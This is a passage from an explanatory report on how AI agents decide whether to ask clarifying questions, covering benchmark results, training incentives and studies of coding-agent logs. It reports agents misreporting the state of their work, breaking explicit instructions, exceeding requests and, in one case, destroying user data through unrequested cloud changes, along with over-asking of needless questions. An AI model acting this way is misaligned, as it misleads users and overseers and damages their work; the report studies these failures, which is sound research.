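Telling the agent that the user was waiting led to 80 more questions and a gain of only 2.3 points. Telling it that the user was very busy led to 62 fewer questions and a loss of 6.6 points. So the questions Sonnet dropped under pressure helped more, on average, than the ones it added when it was free to ask. Sonnet did still tend to ask the questions that mattered more. It averaged about one question per run when the missing detail was critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the detail was benign and the user was very busy.

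Whether agents notice a missing detail also depends on how it was removed. Pu and colleagues tried replacing details with vague wording, such as "the file", instead of deleting them. Vague wording could be harder for agents because it often led them to make a wrong assumption confidently, while a deleted detail sometimes prompted them to ask.

### When agents search instead of asking

A search agent looks things up on the web and writes an answer. If it can't tell what the user means, it can always search again, which can lead it to carry on without asking.

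*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang et al., 2025) contains 210 questions that should not be answerable by search alone. For each question, an annotator chose an obscure answer and a better-known alternative, then described only what the two had in common. For example, a question might give a film's decade, country and plot, all of which also fit a more famous film. A simulated user receives the details that distinguish the two answers and can reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

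GPT-5, the best of 17 models, answered 13.7% of the questions correctly when it could both search and ask. OpenAI's o3 reached 71.5% when it had all the missing details from the start. The table shows how three of the models performed as the researchers changed what the models could use.

| Available to the agent | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge only | 7.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
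| Search | 9.5% | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Questions to the user | 25.2% | 15.7% | 12.9% |
| Search and questions | 13.7% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| All the missing details | 67.9% | 59.1% | 71.5% |

Search alone barely helped, as intended. More surprisingly, none of the eight models in this comparison did better with both search and questions than with questions alone, and GPT-5 did much worse. This is probably because searching took up turns that the agent would otherwise have spent asking questions. With both available, GPT-5 asked a question in only 31% of its turns.

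Allowing more rounds did not change this much. When Deng and colleagues raised the limit from five rounds to 20, GPT-5 asked an average of 1.9 questions per task, up from 1.1. When they forced it to ask at least eight questions before answering, its accuracy rose from 20% to 40%. Claude Sonnet 4 improved only a little when forced to ask more, and GPT-4o-mini, which asked questions in 74% of its turns without being forced, got just 7% of its answers right. An agent needs to work out which question would separate the candidates, and some models did this poorly however often they asked.

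Restricting the user to yes-or-no answers accounts for part of the difficulty. When the simulated user could reply freely, GPT-5 scored 25.7%, still far below the 67.9% it scored when it was given the missing details.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoBench, a test in which an unclear point can come in the middle of a search. Each of its 211 questions, most of them in Chinese, requires a chain of lookups, one to three of which are unclear. A description may fit several people or things, the user may not have specified a version or year, or a ranking word such as "largest" may have more than one standard. Some questions contain a factual error. If the agent picks the wrong entity at one step, it then looks up facts about that entity, and its later searches can all succeed while taking it further from the answer.

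Under a neutral prompt that did not mention ambiguity, the best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, got 43% of the questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 41%, Claude Opus 4.7 got 40%, and Qwen3.6-Max, which hardly ever asked for clarification, got 12%. When models did ask clarifying questions, between 79% and 95% of those questions were accurate, depending on the model.

A prompt that warned of possible ambiguity raised average accuracy across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. Detection of unclear points improved much more, from 45.3% to 64.9% on a measure that combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does. With the warning, Opus 4.7 detected far more unclear points but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

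Tao and colleagues also found that agents often kept searching when they should have asked the user, and that this tended to succeed less often than guessing straight away. The extra searches may not have caused the failures, since agents may search longest on the hardest questions. But a search can't supply a detail that only the user knows. It can turn up more candidates that fit the description, and the agent may collect a lot of evidence about the wrong one.

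### Results for newer models

Most of the models above are from 2024, 2025 or early 2026. More recent ones do far better on HiL-Bench. The Scale Labs ranking, as it stood in early December 2026, includes these scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 50.3 |
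| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT 5.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 4.3 |

The scores appear to be the percentage of the 300 tasks that a model solved in at least one of three runs when it could ask questions. The best models now solve more than three-quarters of the tasks, up from about a quarter for the best model in April. Reference models hardly ever passed these tasks without the missing details, so the new leaders are almost certainly asking for most of what they need. The ranking doesn't show how many unnecessary questions they ask.

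The size of the improvement is a little uncertain because the test or its settings may have changed. Opus 4.6 scores 38% in the ranking, up from 24% in the original comparison, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has risen from 20% to 35%. But GPT 5.3 Codex and GPT 5.4 have hardly moved, and the gap between them and the current leaders is too large for a change of that size to explain.

Newer models are not always better at asking for the missing detail. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.7, and GPT 5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT 5.5, though some of these differences are unreliable because the margin of error is about plus or minus five points.

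Nearly all the scores come from a single harness, which instructs the agent to consult an available, knowledgeable person about anything it cannot resolve. An agent may behave differently without that instruction. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) found that coding products such as Claude Code and Codex rarely used their own question tools on HiL-Bench tasks under default settings, though they tested models from the spring.

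### What these experiments cannot show

People usually leave out details differently from how an experimenter does. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real issues that human reviewers had marked as unclear. The real issues contained more code, error messages and steps for reproducing the problem, which an agent could use to work out some of what was missing. The researchers couldn't use the real issues in the main experiment because nobody had written complete versions to compare them with.

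*HiL-Bench* has more realistic requests, but it excludes every gap that an agent could fill with a sensible guess. In everyday work many gaps have an obvious default, and an agent that asked about each of them would be tiresome. *InteractComp* selects even more strongly against guessing. Its annotators chose each question to make a popular wrong answer attractive, and revised any question that two or more of their three test models could answer without help. These tests show how agents cope when guessing is a bad idea, but not how often that situation arises, so multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by the number of unclear requests in real use would greatly overstate the harm.

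Simulated users also reply at once, never lose patience, and know exactly what they want. In *Ambig-SWE* the user could even name the files to change, which a person reporting a bug often can't do. A real user might be asleep when the question arrives, or might not have thought about the point before, and some would give a wrong answer. In the experiment with the very busy user, only the wording of the prompt changed, and the simulated user still answered every relevant question.

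In some ways, simulated users are less helpful than people. If an agent asks a broad question, a colleague will often mention something useful that the agent didn't know to ask about. The *HiL-Bench* tool rejects broad questions as irrelevant, and it gives only one answer even if a question covers two blockers. The model behind the tool accepted 91% of the questions that people judged acceptable, so agents sometimes asked a good question and got no answer.

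Lucky guesses are another difficulty, because *Ambig-SWE*, *LHAW* and *InteractComp* all count a correct result as a success whether or not the agent had any basis for it. In one *Ambig-SWE* run, Qwen 3 Coder had to fix how a program interpreted two-digit years. It wasn't told the correct rule, so it relied on what it recalled of internet standards, and its solution was correct. The tasks come from public projects, so a model may have seen the actual fix during training. Users with private codebases can't rely on similar guesses being right.

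Counting the best of three runs overstates how reliably a guessing agent does the right task. An agent that chose between two readings of a task by tossing a coin would pick the right one at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time. But a user who delegates a task normally gets one attempt, and would receive the wrong work half the time.

An agent can fail a task without misreading its goal. In the query tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes explored at length without ever running the final query. The pass rates measure how much a missing detail reduces the number of tasks completed, but someone has to read the runs to find out how much of that drop comes from agents finishing a different task.

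## Why agents guess instead of asking

An agent may guess because it didn't notice that anything was missing, because it noticed and carried on regardless, or because asking would have caused more trouble than the occasional mistake. The user sees the same behavior in each case, but the remedies differ. Telling an agent to ask whenever something is unclear won't help if nothing seems unclear to it, and the agent needs no remedy if guessing was the better choice.

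### Failing to notice the gap

The most direct evidence that agents fail to notice missing information comes from their failed runs. Scale Labs used a model to classify more than 3,600 failures on HiL-Bench. When OpenAI's GPT models failed on database queries, 73% to 93% of their tool errors came from calling the right tool with the wrong values, and 76% to 88% of their reasoning errors came from a false belief. The pattern barely changed when the agents could ask questions. An agent that has already settled on the wrong column for a school's "overall" rating has no reason to ask.

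Confidence scores support this. *InteractComp* (Deng et al.) compared models' confidence with their accuracy and found that OpenAI's o3 was far too confident when a question was missing details. With only the ambiguous question and its own knowledge, o3 had an average gap of 61 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The gap shrank to 7 points when o3 had all the missing details, so it could judge its own answers well when the question was complete.

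Models also differ in how they fail. Deng and colleagues attributed 70.5% of GPT-5's failures to answering too soon, with little or no questioning. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly failed later, by settling on the wrong candidate after some searching and asking.

### Noticing and answering anyway

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) used the same questions to test whether models recognise ambiguity and whether they act on it. They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection based on real Google searches. Annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because different actresses played the part in 1982, 1999 and 2014.

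Ten models first answered the questions normally. In a separate task, each model labeled every question as ambiguous or unambiguous. Another model, GPT-5 nano, recorded whether each answer included a clarifying question.

Nine of the ten models correctly labelled between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. But no model asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them, and seven asked on less than 1%. The table shows six of the models. The last column gives their results when they were also given Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question.

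| Model | Ambiguous questions it labelled ambiguous | Clear questions it labelled ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked | The same, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |

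The results for clear questions weaken the claim that the models "know" when a question is ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best at separating them, called ambiguous questions ambiguous only 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. Some of the apparent recognition is just a tendency to call any question ambiguous once a prompt raises the possibility. Still, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet could partly distinguish the two kinds, but they used almost none of that ability in their ordinary answers.

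The retrieved passages raised the models' average accuracy from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on clear ones. But eight of the ten models asked for clarification even less often, and the other two asked as rarely as before. Six models also became worse at labelling ambiguous questions correctly. GPT-4o's accuracy on this task fell from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits both results.

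If the same thing happens in agents, it matters a great deal, because an agent spends much of its run retrieving information. The ledger agent had two full sets of records, but neither showed whether the owner wanted a list or a correction. The asking rates don't carry over directly to agents, though, because they come from older models answering short factual questions, where a wrong guess does little harm.

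The same gap seems to appear in other settings. On HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought on unanswerable tasks than on answerable ones, yet often failed to abstain. The extra length suggests that missing information affects the models' processing, but doesn't show that they identified what was missing.

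### Guessing because a question costs too much

In *LHAW*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less often when the prompt described the user as very busy, as would be expected if agents weigh the burden of asking. So at least one model's guessing depends partly on what it has been told about the user.

GPT-5 did much better on *InteractComp* when it had to ask more questions, so it had been guessing when a question would have helped. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent should ask more, because it leaves out the time a user would spend answering.

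The balance between these causes has probably shifted in the past year. The newest models score high enough on HiL-Bench that they must notice most of its gaps. When they fail to ask, it may be less because they missed the gap and more because their training and instructions encourage guessing.

### What benchmarks and training reward

Most benchmarks score only the finished result. If the test has no user to reply, any guess with some chance of success scores better on average than stopping to ask. An agent with a 30% chance of guessing a missing detail correctly has an expected score of 0.3 if it guesses and zero if it asks. Scale Labs makes a related criticism of the standard coding and database benchmarks, which supply complete specifications and reward only the result. Developers who choose between models on such scores will see no benefit from asking. This has probably made models ask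 less, but nobody has measured how much.

Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, can create the same incentive. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied it on a small scale. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved school maths problems and could also reply "I don't know". If the model is right with probability *p*, a correct answer earns *r* and "I don't know" earns *b*, then answering pays better on average when

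*p* × *r* > *b*

The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, "I don't know" is the better choice only when its reward is above about 0.7. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring gives it no reward, so the model should always answer. The training runs broadly followed this rule, and a model given too much reward for "I don't know" largely stopped answering problems it could often solve. The experiment tested abstaining, but a clarifying question is potentially more valuable because the reply can help the model get the task right.

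Another common explanation is that human raters prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) presents this as speculation. Raters usually compare single replies, so they see the inconvenience of a question but not the better answer that might follow. Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy: simulated users answered the question and then judged the final result. Models trained on those judgements scored 4 to 5 points higher on a measure of how well their answers covered what different users meant. This shows that the timing of the judgement matters, but the experiment involved no human raters.

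*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić et al., 2023) counted questions in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of paired responses. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred responses and 18.4% of the rejected ones. But the preferences are synthetic, so they aren't evidence of what people like, and the count included every kind of question, not only clarifying ones.

Shaikh and colleagues also examined models trained on real human feedback. Preference training reduced "grounding acts" (clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see") by an average of 7% with one training method and 12% with another. These averages combine all three types of act. In a separate experiment with a Mistral model, clarifying questions made up 0.5% of replies before preference training and 0.9% after, a difference within the margin of error. The evidence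 that preference training makes models more presumptuous in general is therefore stronger than the evidence that it suppresses clarifying questions.

Training can also make agents ask more. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), a model fine-tuned on example conversations that included clarifying questions still never asked one. After reinforcement learning that rewarded asking at the right time, it asked on 87% of ambiguous queries, but also on 26% of clear ones. Scale Labs trained a 32-billion-parameter model on HiL-Bench, adding 0.3 to its reward for each question about missing information and subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions on code, and vice versa, so it had learned more than which details database tasks tend to omit.

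Whether a model learns to ask useful questions depends on what it is rewarded for. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents. When another model rewarded it for the quality of its questions, the agents' average success rate fell from 15.4% to 13.2%. When the reward measured how much the user's reply revealed about the goal, success rose to 17.8%. The differences are small, on 165 tasks, but they suggest that a question can seem good without being useful.

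Harness instructions can override what a model learned in training. An operator may use the harness to make an agent work without interruption, or may leave it with no one to ask. In either case, the operator has chosen to have the agent guess. Operators can also change this choice from day to day. For example, OpenTable's customer-service agents follow rules for passing cases to a person, and the company can adjust the thresholds when fewer staff are available.

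### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule is to ask when

chance of a wrong reading × cost of redoing the work > cost of the question

In the ledger example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has misread "reconcile", that redoing the work would take three hours, and that answering a question would take the owner five minutes. Guessing would waste an average of 0.20 × 180 = 36 minutes, so the agent should ask. Asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a misreading is above 5 / 180, or about 3%, so even an agent that is 95% sure of its reading has good reason to ask.

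The result depends on the agent's estimate of the risk of a misreading. An overconfident agent that put this risk at 1% would calculate an expected loss of 1.8 minutes and go ahead without asking. Its arithmetic would be correct, but the rule can't protect the owner from a gap the agent hasn't noticed.

The rule also assumes that the answer will show which task the user wants. Asking "Do you want a list of the differences, or should I correct the ledger?" would probably reduce the 20% risk to almost nothing. A vague question might not reduce it at all, and then even five minutes would be wasted. The value of a question is how much it reduces the risk, multiplied by the harm a mistake would cause.

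Whether guessing is better than asking also depends on whose time counts. If the three hours were entirely the agent's, and the owner would spend only 15 minutes spotting the mistake and explaining it, guessing would take three minutes of the owner's time on average, less than the question would. But someone would have to reconstruct the entries that the ledger agent changed, and the owner might lose money before anyone found the error, so for actions like these the time spent redoing the work is only the minimum loss.

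Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse a more realistic version of the problem, building on an approach they credit to Horvitz in 1999. They separate the burden of being interrupted from the burden of answering, and add the burdens of delay and of searching for the information. In their model, each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and that a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the chance for the next search falls to 21%, after two to 14%, and after three to 8%.

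Their model also shows that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking early. The ledger agent could have sent its question as soon as it found a discrepancy, then carried on matching payments while the owner replied. If it had found the answer first, say in last month's reconciliation, it could have withdrawn the question.

When several agents share one person, one agent's question can delay another's. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no rule applied to each task separately is always optimal. In 864 simulated cases, their method for coordinating questions cut average costs by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. They assume that every answer is correct and that the system can estimate its chance of finding the information. Both assumptions are optimistic for real agents.

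### When guessing is the right choice

Guessing makes sense when a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. If an agent has a 40% chance of picking the wrong colour for a chart and the user can change it in a minute, guessing takes an average of 24 seconds of the user's time, less than most questions would take.

Guessing can also be right when the user is away. If the ledger owner is asleep and the bookkeeper needs something by morning, asking would delay the work overnight. The agent could instead choose the reading whose results are easiest to undo, which here means listing the discrepancies and leaving the ledger alone. If it thought the owner might also want corrections, it could make them in a copy.

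Deciding whether to ask is harder when a task has many small gaps. Suppose there are 20, each with a 5% chance of a wrong guess that would take four minutes to fix. If the agent guesses every time, fixing the mistakes will take four minutes on average. If each question takes the user 30 seconds, asking about everything takes ten minutes, so guessing saves time on average. But if the gaps are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one guess is wrong. The agent should therefore list its main assumptions, so that the user can spot a wrong one without answering 20 questions.

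An agent can also give a conditional answer, such as one total for the calendar year and another for the financial year. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes a training reward that ranks a useful question highest, then a conditional answer, then abstaining. The reward also penalises unsupported assumptions. Conditional answers suit short tasks better than long ones, because an agent can easily report two totals but may not be able to build two versions of a large program.

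### The case against more questions

Telling a model to ask more can make it worse to work with. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated user who had a fixed list of preferences. The user answered relevant questions, corrected wrong assumptions as soon as they appeared, and otherwise told the model to use its best judgement. With no special instructions, both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tended to answer first. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on AmbigQA with an instruction to clarify ambiguities, and with a prompt refined on earlier conversations to avoid both bad guesses and bad questions.

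| GPT-5.4, average per conversation | No instruction | Told to clarify | Refined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions (weighted) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Length in turns | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Final accuracy | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| Conversations with none of these faults | 32% | 25% | 39% |

The instruction to clarify removed about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions, but it more than doubled the length of conversations and didn't improve accuracy. The model sometimes asked for confirmation of something it had already inferred correctly. At other times it split one point into ever finer distinctions, or asked whether to use a sum, an average or a count when the request already implied the answer. The results were better on a chart-making test, where the same instruction raised the share of fault-free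 conversations from 20% to 30%.

This is good evidence against asking indiscriminately on quick tasks. The evidence is weaker for long ones, because the simulated user corrected each wrong assumption immediately. A wrong guess therefore wasted about one turn, compared with three hours in the ledger example.

A model can also ask many needless questions when most requests are clear. In the main dataset that Li and colleagues used, only about 16% of queries were ambiguous. At the rates they measured, their trained model would ask about 14 ambiguous queries and 22 clear ones in every 100. Most of its questions would be unnecessary, even though it was much more likely to ask when a query was ambiguous.

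People also delegate work partly to avoid making every small decision. If a task would take someone 15 minutes, an agent that asks three questions that each take five minutes to answer saves them no time, even if every question is relevant.

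## How often agents ask and misread in everyday use

Everyday requests vary more in clarity than the deliberately unclear ones in benchmarks, and many don't require the agent to ask a question. The best records of everyday use come from coding agents, because their sessions leave detailed logs.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. It measured behaviour by the turn, which starts when Claude begins work on a user's message and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

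Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic presents the rates in a chart. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software vendor's commentary, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%. These second-hand figures fit Anthropic's description.

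Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons for stopping. The table shows the five most common.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about an unclear request. Some of the choices between approaches probably also clarified what the user wanted, while others would have been between technical ways to get the same result. If the mix of reasons was the same on the most complex tasks, Claude asked about a vague request in roughly 2% of turns on those tasks, or up to 8% if every choice between approaches counts.

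Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Claude could have obtained some of that information earlier by asking. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. For privacy reasons, its researchers could not read the transcripts to check.

### Why this does not contradict the benchmarks

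Anthropic measured how many turns contain a question, whether or not the request was unclear, while a benchmark measures how many unclear requests lead to a question. Anthropic's rate therefore cannot show whether agents usually ask when they should. Suppose 1,000 turns on complex tasks contain 164 questions, a rate of 16.4%, and 40 of those questions address an unclear request. If 50 requests were unclear, the agent asked a question for 80% of them, but if 400 were unclear, it did so for only 10%.

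Agents are also more likely to ask questions in interactive sessions, because someone is usually at the keyboard to answer. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), a test of long conversations with coding assistants, Claude Opus 5 asked the user something in about 55% of turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 19%. Yet the two models failed to identify which code the user wanted changed about equally often, in 31% and 29% of turns.

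### A much lower count from open-source developers

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who publish logs of their work with coding agents. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns in these sessions, and users interrupted it slightly more often. The researchers call the difference from Anthropic's result surprising but do not explain it.

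Part of the explanation may be that they appear to have counted only uses of Claude Code's question tool, which presents the user with a set of options. That would miss a question the agent typed at the end of its reply. The mix of tasks also matters. Across all the agents in the collection, questions came up in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, but 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. The developers are also early adopters of a particular logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project.

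In these logs, agents asked questions at a fairly stable rate from January to September 2026, even though newer models became much better over that period at finding missing details on HiL-Bench. One possible reason is that ordinary coding sessions may lack the benchmark's instruction to consult a person.

Users pushed back after roughly 46% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. This category includes users who changed their minds and ordinary bugs in work that the agent had understood, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents should have asked a question. It is also a rough estimate, because the small model's labels matched human labels only 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback.

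Some of the cases were clearly misreadings. One user asked an agent to update a README file, the document that introduces a project, but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

Users also tended to interrupt when Claude Code had finished a plan and was about to carry it out. The tool call marking this point made up 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. A plan shows the user how the agent has interpreted the request, so this is a natural point to object.

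### What developers complained about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, separated misreadings from other kinds of failure. They studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. About 12,200 of the sessions were in code editors and 8,300 on the command line. About 5,800 came from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies overlap.

They used GPT-5.4 to find and classify the breakdowns:

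1. The model read each session as a whole and looked for places where the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. It wrote a record of each breakdown, with quotations from the conversation.
2. In a second pass, the model discarded records that the quotations did not support. This left 16,118 of the original 29,896.
3. The model then labelled each remaining breakdown by its form, its cause, the damage it did and how it ended.

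Two researchers checked 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them genuine. The table shows what went wrong. The shares add up to more than 100% because a breakdown could have several labels.

| Form of breakdown | Share of breakdowns |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| It misreported the state of its work | 23% |
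| It wrote faulty code | 18% |
| It misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10% |
| It ran a faulty command | 3% |

In a typical misreading, a developer asked whether a web page could be paginated, and the agent added infinite scrolling, which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The agent called this pagination, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page.

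Tang and colleagues attribute 44% of the misreadings to an underspecified instruction, as in this example. The others had a different cause or one that couldn't be determined from the log. The 44% is approximate, since the model's labels for causes matched the researchers' only 72% of the time.

Another developer asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape. This case counted as both a misreading and doing more than the developer asked. Of the cases in which an agent did too much, 39% also involved a misreading.

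Broken instructions are harder to classify. One agent was supposed to make a minimal database change to allow blanks in a single column, but expanded it into a full migration. In 74% of the cases in this category, the labelling model found that the agent had received a clear instruction and failed to follow it. A log rarely shows whether the agent misunderstood the instruction, lost track of it or disregarded it. The 27% is therefore the safer figure for misread goals, although some of the broken instructions probably belong with them.

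Breakdowns of all kinds occurred about 13 times per 100 user turns in code editors and five times per 100 on the command line. Multiplying these rates by the share of breakdowns that were misreadings in each setting gives roughly one visible misreading every 27 turns in an editor and one every 80 on the command line. These rates are far lower than the 46% pushback rate in *SWE-chat*, partly because Tang and colleagues discarded anything the quotations did not clearly support and counted each breakdown once, even if the developer complained about it several times.

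The overall rate of breakdowns fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The share of breakdowns that were misreadings did not clearly change in either setting, while the share that were broken instructions rose in both.

### What the breakdowns cost and how they ended

Most of the breakdowns, 90.5%, only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking a build. Only 11 cases, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent's changes to the cloud configuration replaced the directory of user accounts and destroyed existing user data.

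These figures cover every form of breakdown, so the figures for misreadings alone might differ. They also don't measure lost effort, so a two-minute correction and a wasted afternoon fall into the same category if neither damaged the project. The severity labels are the least reliable in the study, matching the researchers' own judgements 64% of the time.

A resolution was visible in the logs in only 9.3% of cases. Some of the rest may also have been resolved, because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that a fix worked. Of the visible resolutions, 91.5% came from the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, 5.5% from the developer taking over, and 3.0% from the agent correcting itself.

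The study included a breakdown only if the developer had objected at some point, so the 3.0% leaves out misreadings that an agent noticed and fixed before the user saw them. It therefore does not measure how often agents catch their own mistakes overall. Self-correction was more common when the computer signalled the error. Agents corrected themselves in about a fifth of the resolved cases involving faulty commands, which often produce an error message at once.

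### Misreadings that nobody complained about

A study based on complaints misses every misreading that the user did not notice. For example, the owner of the supplier ledger might see a difference of £0.00 and thank the agent. Tang and colleagues also excluded cases where a developer silently rejected the work or corrected the code by hand, since these cases would not appear in the conversation.

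The *SWE-chat* logs also leave out sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, because those sessions never reach the public record. Some of the worst cases of agents pursuing the wrong goal are therefore probably missing from both studies.

Evidence from chatbots suggests that silent failures can be very common. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations and found that in 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. When they replaced the original replies, from around 2024, with replies from three newer models, the number of failures fell sharply, but the vast majority were still invisible. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) uses the same categories of failure, including one in which the user accepts a confident wrong answer and may build on it, and another in which the user stops replying.

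If the same proportion applied to coding agents, there would be nearly four silent failures for each one that drew a complaint. The ratio is probably lower for coding failures in general, because developers run the code and see when it crashes. But a program that does the wrong task may run without crashing, so misreadings probably go unnoticed more often than other coding errors.

### Who recovers from a misunderstanding

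Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how users' knowledge affects the results of their Claude Code sessions. It covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished. Claude made the other 30%, which gave it many opportunities to resolve ambiguities in the task without asking the user.

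Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript on a five-point scale. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. It covered only expertise in the task at hand, so a senior engineer could be rated a novice in an unfamiliar programming language.

Anthropic then compared sessions whose transcripts contained solid evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. The comparison adjusted for the kind and value of the work, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software-related job.

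| Outcome of troubled sessions | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 4% | 15% |
| At least partial success | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

A session counted as a verified success only if the user was judged to have achieved their aim and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, committed work or the user's explicit approval. Most of the benefit of expertise came from having some knowledge of the subject. Users in the middle of the expertise scale reached partial success about as often as experts, and abandoned few sessions.

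Anthropic concludes that people who know the subject recover more easily from errors and misunderstandings. This is plausible, but the study doesn't separate misunderstandings from failed tests and other technical problems. The expertise rating also depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude. Since correction is one of the main ways a session recovers, users who recover are more likely to be rated as experts. The real gap could also be wider than reported, because a novice who approves the wrong work without realising it could be recorded as a success.

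Knowing how to program seems to matter less than knowing the subject. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and notices when it mishandles an unusual case. Such an accountant might well ask what had happened to the second £1,800 payment in the supplier ledger.

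## How a wrong reading becomes fixed during a run

At step 2, the ledger agent noted a difference of £2,340 "to resolve". That wording was based on a guess about what the owner wanted, and the agent could still have dropped the guess without having to undo anything. By step 6, it had altered the ledger to fit the guess, although nothing since step 2 had confirmed it.

### How a guess comes to look like a fact

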